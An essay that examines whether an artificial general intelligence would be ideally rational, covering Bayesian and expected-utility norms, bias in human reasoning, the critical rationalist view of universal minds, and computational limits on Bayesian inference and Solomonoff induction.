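# Would artificial general intelligences be ideally rational? The possible sources of rationality in a mind

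## What it would mean for a general intelligence to be ideally rational

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system able to learn and solve problems in every domain where people can. Ideal rationality means perfect conformity to norms of belief and choice, with no allowance for limits of time, memory or knowledge of logic. Whether an AGI would be ideally rational is an open question, though a good deal of writing on AI takes the answer for granted. According to *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, writers on AI risk usually imagine a system that wants a particular thing, assume its intelligence and rationality are infinite, and work out what would follow.

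Definitions of AGI do not settle whether it would be ideally rational, because they hardly mention rationality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides that proficiency into ten abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed. The parts of this list closest to rationality are deduction, induction, planning and some knowledge of probability, and nothing on it measures whether a system's beliefs fit together or its preferences are consistent. OpenAI's definition, listed in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is economic, and describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable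 Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), says explicitly that AGI is not omniscience, and expects such systems to have limited knowledge and to take shortcuts to save time and energy. So a system could count as AGI and still have the reasoning faults of a well-educated adult.

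There are two kinds of rationality: epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs well, and instrumental rationality is choosing well given one's beliefs and goals. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* describes them as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and "systematically achieving your values". *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, a Big Questions Online essay for a general audience, instead describes epistemic rationality as having beliefs that are commensurate with the available evidence. Accuracy and fit with the evidence usually go together, but a juror who convicts because of a skilful forgery has a false belief that fits all the evidence she has seen, and she would not be irrational under the ideal theories described below.

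Instrumental rationality has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends", and it separates the question of what would make her attitudes cohere from the question of what she has reason to do. A man who drinks heavily because he wants to ruin his health is coherent, even if he has no reason to ruin it.

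### The norms and their formulas

The best-known ideal for belief is Bayesian. It starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. At any one time, an agent's credences should obey the axioms of probability:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
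- P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of all the possibilities under consideration.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

The second norm, conditionalization, governs change. An agent who learns E, and nothing else, should move to

P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

In other words, she drops every possibility that E excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If she thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another beforehand, she still does. Writing P(H | E) for the credence in H given E, and rearranging, yields Bayes' theorem:

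P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the credence before the evidence arrives, is the prior.

These axioms require logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A truth of logic holds in every possibility, so its credence has to be 1. If A implies B, then B holds wherever A does, so P(B) cannot be lower than P(A). An agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that no mathematician has yet proved. Einstein, unlike an ideal reasoner, had to work out what his theory implied. In 1915 he found that general relativity implied an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory without any new observations.

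For choice, the standard norm is to maximise expected utility, a weighted average of how much the agent values each possible outcome of an act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it in the entry on expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The entry's example is an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The ranking of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella comes to 4.4 against 4, and the advice reverses.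 How strongly an agent prefers one thing to another matters, as well as the order.

An agent's utilities can be derived from her preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), gives the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under these axioms, the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she likes one gamble at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, she likes the first at least as well as the third (transitivity). If she ranks three gambles as best, middle and worst, she is indifferent between the middle one and some mixture of the other two (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers (independence). If an agent satisfies all four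 axioms, her preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function.

On this reading, choosing ideally means choosing coherently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Philosophers have challenged even this minimal account over outcomes of infinite value, goods that an agent cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk, so there is no single agreed standard for being "ideally rational".

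### One calculation, and what it leaves open

*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) gives an example from breast cancer screening. In some region, 1% of women have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of women who have it and 9% of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

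The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways to get a positive result, with cancer and without it. Counting people makes the answer less surprising. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer.

Anyone who accepts the inputs must accept the output. The 1% prior came from counts of other women, which the doctor applies to this patient because she considers the patient typical. If a patient's symptoms had already put the prior at 10%, the same positive result would mean a probability of about 53%. For most beliefs, there are no such counts from which to set a prior.

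The two Bayesian norms permit any prior that obeys the axioms, including some perverse ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird-watcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Suppose that before she set out, she gave a credence of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the first 101 ravens would all be black, 0.009 to the hypothesis that the first hundred would be black and the next one not, and 0.99 to the hypothesis that the first hundred would include a raven of another colour. Her observations rule out the third hypothesis, so she rescales her credences in the other two and becomes 90% sure that the next raven will not be black, without violating either norm. Subjective Bayesians accept that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians want a further norm, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise, but that norm has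 long been controversial.

Conditionalization only redistributes credence among the hypotheses an agent already has, so it can't add a new one. A physicist in 1900 could have conditionalized on Mercury's orbit for the rest of his life without arriving at general relativity. Under some proposals, an agent who learns of a new theory keeps the ratio between her credences in the old ones. If she had two theories in the ratio 1:2 and gives the new one a weight of x, the ratio becomes 1:2:x, and her credence in the first theory falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + x). This rule is sensible, but somebody still has to invent the theory and choose x.

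The norms also make no allowance for how much computation they require. The screening example takes a few multiplications. But an agent with arbitrary credences would need a number for every combination of answers to the questions it considers. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* mentions the extreme case, AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises reward. In theory, no other agent outperforms AIXI by more than a finite constant, but no computer can run it. What a reasoner with limited time and memory ought to do instead is a separate subject.

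### Competent but biased, coherent but wrong

Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the screening question at the start of a training session. Although the question came from their own field, 60% answered that the chance of cancer was 80% to 90%, when the correct answer was about 9%. Another 19% answered 1%. Because so many of the answers were wrong in the same way, the error is a bias, meaning a systematic departure from a stated norm. Random error would have scattered the answers around 9%.

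A bias is different from a false belief and from a limit of capacity. A doctor who correctly works out that the chance of cancer is 9%, and concludes that the patient does not have it, will be wrong about one time in eleven even though her reasoning is sound. Another doctor may know Bayes' rule but be unable to do the sum in her head during a consultation, though she could do it on paper. A third may think that a test which catches 90% of cancers makes cancer 90% likely whenever it comes back positive. That is a mistaken idea about how to reason, and using paper would only help her calculate the wrong quantity more exactly.

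Mistaken or missing ideas probably explain much of the gynaecologists' error. By the end of the single session, 87% of them could do the calculation, although their brains had not become any faster. As *A Taxonomy of Bias* explains, the psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the term "mindware gap" for cases where an intelligent person reasons badly because they lack some piece of knowledge, such as how to handle probabilities.

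Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students before and after an hour's training. On a question stated in percentages, about a third were right beforehand and 64% afterwards. But on a question stated in plain counts of people, 68% were right before any training, so many students who failed the first question could manage the second, where the numbers were in a more convenient form. The format may not explain all of the difference, because one question was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about members of a choir. The researchers also repeated the same questions straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. Gigerenzer remarks that the format makes no difference to a computer program, which is surely right for a program with Bayes' rule written into it.

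Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, describe almost two decades of argument over how people's reasoning differs from normative models. The discrepancy may be due to errors in people's reasoning, a problem with the question they were asked, or the wrong choice of norm.

Unlike the gynaecologists, the bird-watcher makes no error in reasoning and violates no Bayesian norm, but she is wrong about ravens if they go on being black. Her prior could make her wrong about one raven after another while her beliefs remained coherent.

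### Hardware, architecture and ideas

A fault in a mind's reasoning could come from its hardware, its architecture or its ideas. The hardware is the physical machine, which has a certain speed, memory and reliability. The architecture is the set of built-in algorithms by which the mind learns, infers and decides. The mind acquires its ideas later, and they may include Bayes' rule. More hardware can fix a shortage of memory, and an argument or a lesson can correct a mistaken idea. The source of a bias is harder to identify, because either the architecture or the ideas could produce it.

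Armstrong separates hardware from the rest when he defines an AI as an algorithm "implemented on some device", but the separation is not clean. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone, because software acts on the world only through something that interprets it. The survey's example is a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Simplicity here depends on the choice of a reference computer, and a suitable choice can make any program score as optimal. Architecture and ideas are also hard to separate, because a trained neural network stores facts and habits of inference in the same set of numbers. The division is still useful, if only because it requires anyone who claims that an AGI would be rational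 to say which part would make it so.

Some authors would define intelligence in a way that settles part of the question, but only a small part. Armstrong thinks that "intelligence" has too many connotations and prefers "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. If intelligence means that, a superintelligence is instrumentally rational by definition. But by his definition a human-level AI only has to do each task as well as an average person would, which falls short of maximising expected utility, and he explicitly does not ask whether the agent's inner process matches any particular account of reasoning. The definition also gives no reason to expect that the systems engineers build will satisfy it.

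Faster hardware, a better architecture or better ideas might make an AGI rational. So might influences outside these layers, such as rivals who exploit its inconsistencies, critics who argue with it, or a training process that rewards right answers. The system might also make itself rational by rewriting itself. Which of these could work, and would the result be accurate beliefs, coherent beliefs, or success in reaching its goals?

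## The argument that a mind able to learn anything can still reason badly

By definition, an AGI can learn in every domain where people can, and people can learn to reason better. Critical rationalists agree that an AGI could therefore unlearn whatever biases it started with, but they deny that anything guarantees it will. Critical rationalism is Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing and criticizing guesses, and that no method guarantees truth. The philosopher David Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, thinks that justification has no important place in rationality. He would ask how to expose a theory's shortcomings instead of asking what justifies it.

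### From universal computers to universal minds

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), give overlapping versions of one argument:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains are universal computers. The hardware of an AGI could therefore surpass a brain only in speed and memory, and technology can give people more of both.
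3. A mind that can create knowledge at all can create any knowledge that any other mind can create.
4. All such minds learn by guessing and by criticising their guesses, and they can go wrong at both.
5. So an AGI can hold mistaken ideas, including ideas about how to reason.

The model for this argument is Alan Turing's universal machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It reads a description of another machine and carries out that machine's steps one at a time, so it can do whatever the other machine can. A laptop can do the same until its memory runs out, and so can the chip in a washing machine, an example Deutsch uses in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by Joseph Walker. Manufacturers once designed circuits that could only run washing machines, and later found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip. Deutsch also argues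 that a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer think as a person does, although he sees no sign that anybody is close to writing it.

Some people suspect that some minds could have special hardware for thoughts that others can't have. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things beyond us, as we understand quantum mechanics and apes do not. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replies that a special piece of brain for love or for mathematical insight would still have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job. That leaves only speed and memory as differences between minds, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that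 technology to speed up their own thinking.

The argument moves from computers to minds with the idea of a universal knowledge creator, a mind that can create any knowledge that any other mind can create. Deutsch's term "universal explainer" means nearly the same thing. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, people are universal knowledge creators, dogs create no knowledge at all, and nothing lies in between. Guessing and criticising work on any subject, so a designer who wanted a mind that could create knowledge only about plumbing would have to add something to block other subjects. A dog runs sophisticated programs produced by evolution, with some adjustable settings. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, likewise uses knowledge that its programmers put into it.

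Deutsch's discussion of how early humans copied each other's skills helps explain why every mind should learn by guessing. A child who watches an elder cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling has to work out what the groove is for, because the movements alone don't reveal their purpose. As with a new scientific theory, Bayesian updating can't supply the idea, so she has to guess it. Most guesses are wrong, so she also needs to criticise them, and her criticisms are guesses too.

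An AGI that learns in this way would pick up its first ideas, including mistaken ones, from the people around it. Some of these might be anti-rational memes, ideas that spread by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them. A faster processor would not necessarily help. People don't use their brains to full capacity either, and on this view the usual reason is that they lack some other idea or hold one that blocks it.

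The argument's claim that computers are universal is a mathematical result about idealised machines, but its claim that minds are universal is a conjecture. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and allows that there may be intermediate levels. The critical rationalists' conclusion hardly depends on this conjecture, because any mind that learns by fallible guesswork can be wrong about how to reason, whether or not it can learn everything. The conjecture matters for the more optimistic claim that a mind can always correct such mistakes.

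Critical rationalists also reject the Bayesian standard of ideal rationality. They accept probabilities for events, such as a woman in a screening programme having cancer, but refuse to put a probability on a theory such as general relativity, because nobody can know whether someone will refute it next year. They think an idea either has an unanswered criticism against it or it doesn't. A Bayesian and a critical rationalist would therefore disagree about what an ideally rational AGI would be like, but they would agree that most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists got the screening question wrong.

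### The exchange on LessWrong

The user curi defended this view in *Popperian Decision making*, a post from early April 2011 on LessWrong, where most participants preferred Bayesian methods. The post sets out a procedure for choosing between ideas without justifying any of them. Anyone may propose or criticise an idea, and a criticised idea is rejected, though a modified version counts as new. If exactly one idea survives, the decision-maker uses it. If several survive, they are all rejected, because each should have explained what was wrong with its rivals. If none survives and the decision can't wait, the decision-maker proposes something less ambitious, such as "I need to do something, so I will do A". The old criticisms of A may not apply to this more modest proposal.

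One commenter objected that all the difficulty lies in the criticising. Suppose one computer program rejects every idea that does not contain the letter e exactly five times, and another rejects every idea that is not on blue paper. If they followed curi's procedure faithfully together, they would settle on the first idea on blue paper with exactly five e's. The procedure only finds good ideas if the critics are already good. This is a serious problem for the procedure as a complete theory of knowledge, but it supports curi's pessimism about AI, since a program could keep guessing and criticising and still accept nonsense.

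Another commenter wanted an algorithm that a computer program could use to reach rational beliefs. curi replied that there isn't one, and that "AIs will not be more rational than people". curi expected AIs to lack a few human flaws, such as worrying about being fat, but to make new mistakes of their own, as children left on a desert island to found their own culture would. In curi's view, an AI's rationality would depend mainly on how well it was educated.

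In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch explains how a mind can be a program even though no algorithm leads to rational beliefs. An algorithm, in the mathematical sense, must halt when it has computed the function it was designed for. A physicist who takes on an unsolved problem may return after a year with a solution, with nothing, or with an argument that the problem is insoluble. A program could behave the same way, but nobody could prove in advance that it would end up with the truth.

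A critic replied to curi's remarks about AI that an AI's rationality will depend on how its designers design its mind, including whether they build in biases. The critic added that even a biased AI "still might be orders of magnitude more rational than a human being". curi asked in what sense a universal knowledge creator could have a built-in bias. The critic answered that most possible minds, including human ones, probably have some because of the algorithms and shortcuts they use.

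This reply draws on an idea from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and LessWrong's best-known author, pictures all possible minds as a vast space where humanity is a tiny dot. Two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This makes both "every AI will be rational" and "no AI will be more rational than people" look rash. But some general claims still hold. For example, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt.

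curi and the critic were partly arguing about different things. curi ran together two claims: that no built-in bias is permanent, and that no mind is guaranteed to be rational. Neither implies that AIs will be no more rational than people. Of two groups of children on two desert islands, one might found a culture with far fewer mistakes than ours, even though nothing guaranteed that it would. The critic, for their part, never claimed that an AI would be free of error. Someone else in the thread pointed out that a biased AI might equally be orders of magnitude *less* rational than people, and the critic agreed.

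So the exchange does not refute the claim that no mind is guaranteed to be rational. The claim that no built-in bias is permanent needs more examination, because if it is true, an AGI might approach ideal rationality given enough time.

### Whether a mind can remove any of its biases

When Patel asked Deutsch whether a mind's software could be genetic, Deutsch said it could, but that this "doesn't mean it's immutable". Inborn software is what a mind starts with. curi similarly asked how a bias could matter much in the long term if we can change it.

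A computer is universal if, for every program, some input will make it behave as that program would. So a universal computer running a biased program could run an unbiased one, but someone or something has to supply the input. A biased mind on its own has to use its biased reasoning to look for the correction, so it might never find it, even though universality shows that the correction is reachable.

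Searching blindly for ideas is hopeless because there are too many possibilities. A sentence of 125 characters, stored at eight bits per character, is one of 2^1000 possible strings, or about 10^301. curi agreed in the thread that generating conjectures at random would be too slow, and suggested that an AI could make small random changes to ideas it already had. This shortcut is sensible, but it makes some ideas easy to find and puts others effectively out of reach, depending on where the mind starts. curi had also said that the details of how a mind generates and evaluates ideas hardly matter, because minds are universal. But they matter a great deal in practice, because a mind that could eventually reach any idea might need 10^290 years to find a particular one.

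A bias in how a mind judges criticism is harder still to remove, because it may lead the mind to reject the criticism that would correct it. Suppose a doctor believes that an experienced clinician's judgement should outrank any statistic. The best evidence against her belief is statistics on how often experienced clinicians are wrong, and she will overrule them. Other biases still allow a mind to accept criticism of them. The program that accepts only ideas on blue paper would accept an essay against judging ideas by their paper if someone printed the essay on blue paper.

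curi saw the danger of getting stuck. An AI might use criticisms as filters, so that it never generated ideas they would rule out. This would be safe, curi thought, as long as the AI could switch the filters off and modify them, and the filters did not block ideas for modifying them. Those are requirements on the AI's architecture, and a designer could fail to meet them. On whether people can think themselves into a state they can't get out of, curi wrote "I don't know if that's impossible or not", though curi doubted that it happens in practice.

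*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, by the Twitter user EpistemicHope, makes a similar argument about goals. A student who wonders whether to become a doctor will consider the money, the lives he could save, and whether he would be happy. If someone urges him to spend his life painting things orange instead, because there would then be more orange things, he will ignore the argument, even though it is valid, because he does not care about orange things. An agent can revise any of its goals, but only on the basis of other goals it has at the time. If the same holds for standards of reasoning, a mind that starts with bad ones must use them to judge their replacements.

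A critical rationalist could reply that minds have many standards, which often conflict. The doctor who distrusts statistics may also hate losing patients, and a few unexpected deaths might change her mind when statistics didn't. Such conflicts probably explain how people escape many of their errors. But whether a mind escapes an error this way depends on which standards it happens to have and what happens to it.

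Deutsch himself believes that our prehistoric ancestors could think creatively, yet almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures trained children to dread any novel behaviour. Some of these people already had the full mental potential of people today. The account is speculative, but if it is right, universal minds can go on making a correctable mistake for thousands of generations.

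### Two chess programs on one computer

Two chess programs can run on the same universal computer and differ enormously in strength. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in each position and the computer can evaluate a million positions a second. One program searches every line of play to a fixed depth. Searching six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, takes 30^6 evaluations, or 729 million. With three minutes per move, the program has time for only 180 million, so it can search five moves ahead but not six.

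The second program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. At any given depth, this gives the same result as the full search. In the best case, searching ten moves ahead takes about 2 × 30^5 evaluations, or 49 million, which the program can easily complete in three minutes. So the second program can look up to twice as far ahead on the same hardware and will usually win, although the first could match it with unlimited time.

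The first program is slow but not biased. If its author had also programmed it to assign a higher value to a knight than to a queen, it would trade queens for knights for as long as it ran, even though the same computer could run a program with better values. A faster computer would not correct the error and would only help the program find more ways to make the trade.

Deutsch would object that an AGI does not work like a chess program. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from restricting their search more narrowly to promising lines. An AGI could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or give up chess altogether. He told Pinker that a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity, but unable to think about uranium, could never have invented nuclear power. Narrowing a search can therefore exclude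 the answer when nobody knows where it lies. But the chess example is only meant to show that two programs running on the same machine can perform very differently at the same task, and this is also true when the task is judging evidence.

*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* gives the example of multiplying long numbers. People can learn to do this, but their brains use an enormously complicated general-purpose system and orders of magnitude more computation than a few lines of code would need. A person can overcome this handicap by using a calculator, but she can't hand over the judging of arguments unless someone first works out how to judge them better and writes the program.

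Deutsch more or less grants this in Walker's dialogue. When Pinker doubted that a universal machine would be much use for driving a car or changing a baby, Deutsch answered that it would mainly lack the knowledge. A universal machine can run a program for any task, but almost none of those programs are built in, so it would also have to acquire the knowledge of how to reason well.

### Finite memory, and explaining as against computing

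Strictly speaking, no brain is universal, because infinitely many programs are too large to fit in its finite memory. Deutsch answers that the limit makes no difference until a machine reaches it, and that people can extend their memories with paper and computers. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. A notebook can store every line of a long proof, but understanding the proof may require keeping more of it in mind at once than a reader can. An AGI would have the same kind of limit, though perhaps a much higher one. But the limit probably doesn't cause the biases that matter most in practice, since most of the gynaecologists learned to do the screening calculation within one training session.

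A deeper objection is that explaining is not much like computing, because an explainer has to come up with the explanation, whereas a universal computer runs any program it is given. Turing could prove a theorem about universal computers because he had an exact definition of a computing machine. Explanation has no such definition, and *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* concedes that critical rationalists can't yet formalise "idea", "explanation" or "criticism". A critical rationalist can still argue from physics that if any physical being can find an explanation, then some program can find it, and a big enough brain could run that program. But this doesn't show that human brains run such a program now.

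Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences between people. By his figures, between 21% and 24% of American adults fell into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, these differences are in software and culture. He compared these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel then cited twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, and said this seemed to point to hardware. Deutsch thought such studies leave too many things uncontrolled, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance.

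Whether Patel or Deutsch is right, an AGI could have a general ability to learn and never learn to reason well. If Patel is right, people differ in what they can come to understand, and they may not all be universal explainers. If Deutsch is right, everyone is a universal explainer, but some people still never learn things that others find easy.

### Whether there are partial knowledge creators

curi told the LessWrong critic that there are no half-minds, just as there are no half-computers. The critic proposed a counterexample, a machine with only three basic operations: output zero, add one to a number, or pick one number from a list. curi replied that this was hardly a mind, and it is in fact a feeble computer. Even if it can chain its operations together, it can add a fixed amount to a number but can't add two numbers from its list.

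A better counterexample is a programming language in which the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts. Programs in this language can add, multiply and test whether a number is prime, and they always halt. But they can't compute everything that an ordinary computer can. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for them. So half-computers are mathematically possible, but engineers seldom build them because universal ones are cheap, as Deutsch's washing machine illustrates. Whether half-minds exist therefore depends on what evolution and engineers have produced.

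Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, which it may do without ever having seen it done. This looks like a guess and a test. Deutsch credited the cat's genes, comparing it to a wolf that runs through forests it has never seen by using an inborn program. Another wolf would do the same thing in the same circumstances. That predictability can't be what separates wolves from thinkers, since Deutsch also allows that an AGI's program could be deterministic, and two identical copies of it would then behave alike in the same circumstances. He would have to rely on where the knowledge came from, and it is hard to say how much of the cat's trick was already in its genes.

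In the comments under *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, people discussed AlphaZero, then new, which had taught itself chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone. One reply was that the important knowledge belonged to its programmers, who knew that self-play works for board games and not for poetry. A critic complained that even a machine that formed and tested its own scientific hypotheses would not satisfy the other side. The response was that any such machine could also, in theory, scuba dive and run a nail salon. Someone then brought up Adam, a robot scientist that forms hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments that could refute them, and carries out the experiments in an automated laboratory. Adam rediscovered parts of yeast biology, but nobody has suggested that it could do unrelated tasks like these.

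A defender of the all-or-none claim must say either that Adam is a universal knowledge creator, which is hard to believe, or that it creates no knowledge, because its designers supplied the framework in which it guesses. But people also guess within frameworks they inherited from evolution and their teachers.

The post states that AlphaGo can't learn to ride a bicycle or post to LessWrong, and that if it could do such things it would already be universal. This test is outdated, since language models now write passable forum posts. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch praised ChatGPT but saw no sign of AGI, so he evidently does not accept writing posts as a sufficient test.

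Proofs of open mathematical problems are a better example. When an AI system proves a conjecture that no mathematician had proved, its programmers can't have supplied the proof, because they didn't have it. The proof is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and mathematicians can check it and build on it. Deutsch could still class the system with chess programs. The conjecture is a fixed goal, and a computer can check a fully formal proof mechanically, so the system may only be searching an enormous tree skillfully. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and a correct proof need not explain much.

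This defence has some force against a system that only proves statements people give it, but much less against one that invents a new concept or notices that two problems are difficult for the same reason, since that is how mathematicians explain things. A system that could do this in mathematics but not in biology, for example, would be a partial knowledge creator. If critical rationalists reclassified every such success as not really creative, their all-or-none claim would fail Popper's own test of a scientific theory, because it would rule nothing out.

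If partial knowledge creators exist, the claim that no built-in bias is permanent is false for them. A system that can create knowledge only in some subjects may be unable to correct a bias because the idea it needs lies outside those subjects. For example, it might prove deep theorems but still make the gynaecologists' mistake.

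## What faster hardware and better algorithms can guarantee

Even if nothing guarantees that a mind will lose its biases, engineers might build one that starts with fewer. People inherited some of their biases from evolution, and an AI need not share them. Yudkowsky (2001) writes in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that "observer-biased beliefs evolve in imperfectly deceptive social organisms." Suppose a man wants to lead his tribe mainly for his own benefit. If he promises to govern for everyone's good and knows he is lying, his neighbours may notice. He will be more convincing if he believes the promise. Over many generations, people who overrate their own fairness may therefore do better than people who see themselves accurately. An AI has no such ancestry, so it would have this bias only if it came from another source. Yudkowsky also notes that transistors run faster than neurons and that engineers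 can add computing power to an AI.

This argument shows that designers can leave a bias out, but not that they will. The chess program that values a knight above a queen got its bias from its author, not from evolution. An AI that learns from human writing will encounter many self-serving arguments and may learn to argue the same way. Evolution probably explains little of the gynaecologists' error about screening, since most of them stopped making it after one training session.

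Yudkowsky advises designers to start by imagining a perfect result, before they know which parts of it are impossible. Mathematicians already know a good deal about which parts of ideal rationality are impossible.

### How much speed buys

Thirty yes-or-no questions can require about a billion credences. A Bayesian network reduces that number by recording which questions bear directly on which others. If each question depends directly on at most three others, the network can use thirty tables of at most eight numbers each, or at most 240 numbers in all.

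Storing beliefs in this form takes little memory, but drawing conclusions from them may take a lot of computation. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method. This is because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Take a formula with n yes-or-no variables, set each variable by a fair coin flip, and add a final node that is true exactly when the formula is true. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so finding out whether it is above zero also settles whether the puzzle has a solution.

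Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the answer is NP-hard if the method must guarantee its accuracy. Suppose a reasoner learns that the formula is true and asks how likely it is that the first coin landed heads. If every solution has heads, the answer is 1, and if none does, the answer is 0. She can distinguish these cases with an estimate that is always within less than one half of the truth. If some solutions have heads and others have tails, she can choose either. She fixes the first coin accordingly, asks about the second, and continues until she has solved the puzzle after n questions.

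Faster hardware helps little if each added proposition doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can check every combination of 46 propositions in a day. A computer a million times faster can do this for 66 propositions in the same time, because a million is about 2^20. Another millionfold increase in speed adds another 20.

These results concern the worst case, and they rest on the widely held but unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. In many networks, inference is fast. If 300 propositions form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before, about 1,200 multiplications are enough to work out the probability of the last one, although the propositions have 2^300 possible combinations of true and false. Inference is also fast when at most one path connects any two propositions and each depends directly on only a few others.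 In more complicated networks, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many propositions the reasoner has to consider at once.

A designer could therefore make an AGI fast by giving it a simplified model of the world, but this can introduce a bias. In the screening example, a positive test raises the probability of cancer from 1% to about 9%. Suppose a second radiologist reads the same image and always agrees with the first. The second reading adds no information, so the probability should stay at about 9%. A system that treats the two readings as independent to simplify the calculation will raise the probability to about 50%. It will make the same mistake with every such patient, however fast it runs.

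### Solomonoff induction

If computation cost nothing, a reasoner could use a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which supplies both the hypotheses and their priors. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about a sequence of observations. Take a universal computer and feed it random bits, decided by coin flips. The prior probability that its output begins with the string x is

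M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a program of 20 bits about one in a million, so simpler hypotheses start with more credence. To predict the next bit, the reasoner conditionalizes. The probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

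*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence x. If some program generates the sequence, a reasoner using this method who always predicts the likelier next bit will only ever make at most K(x) mistakes. Whenever she is wrong, the programs that predicted correctly had at most half of the remaining weight, so each mistake at least halves what is left. But the shortest program that generates the sequence never drops out, and it alone has a weight of 2^(−K(x)). More than K(x) mistakes would leave less total weight than that one program has, which is impossible.

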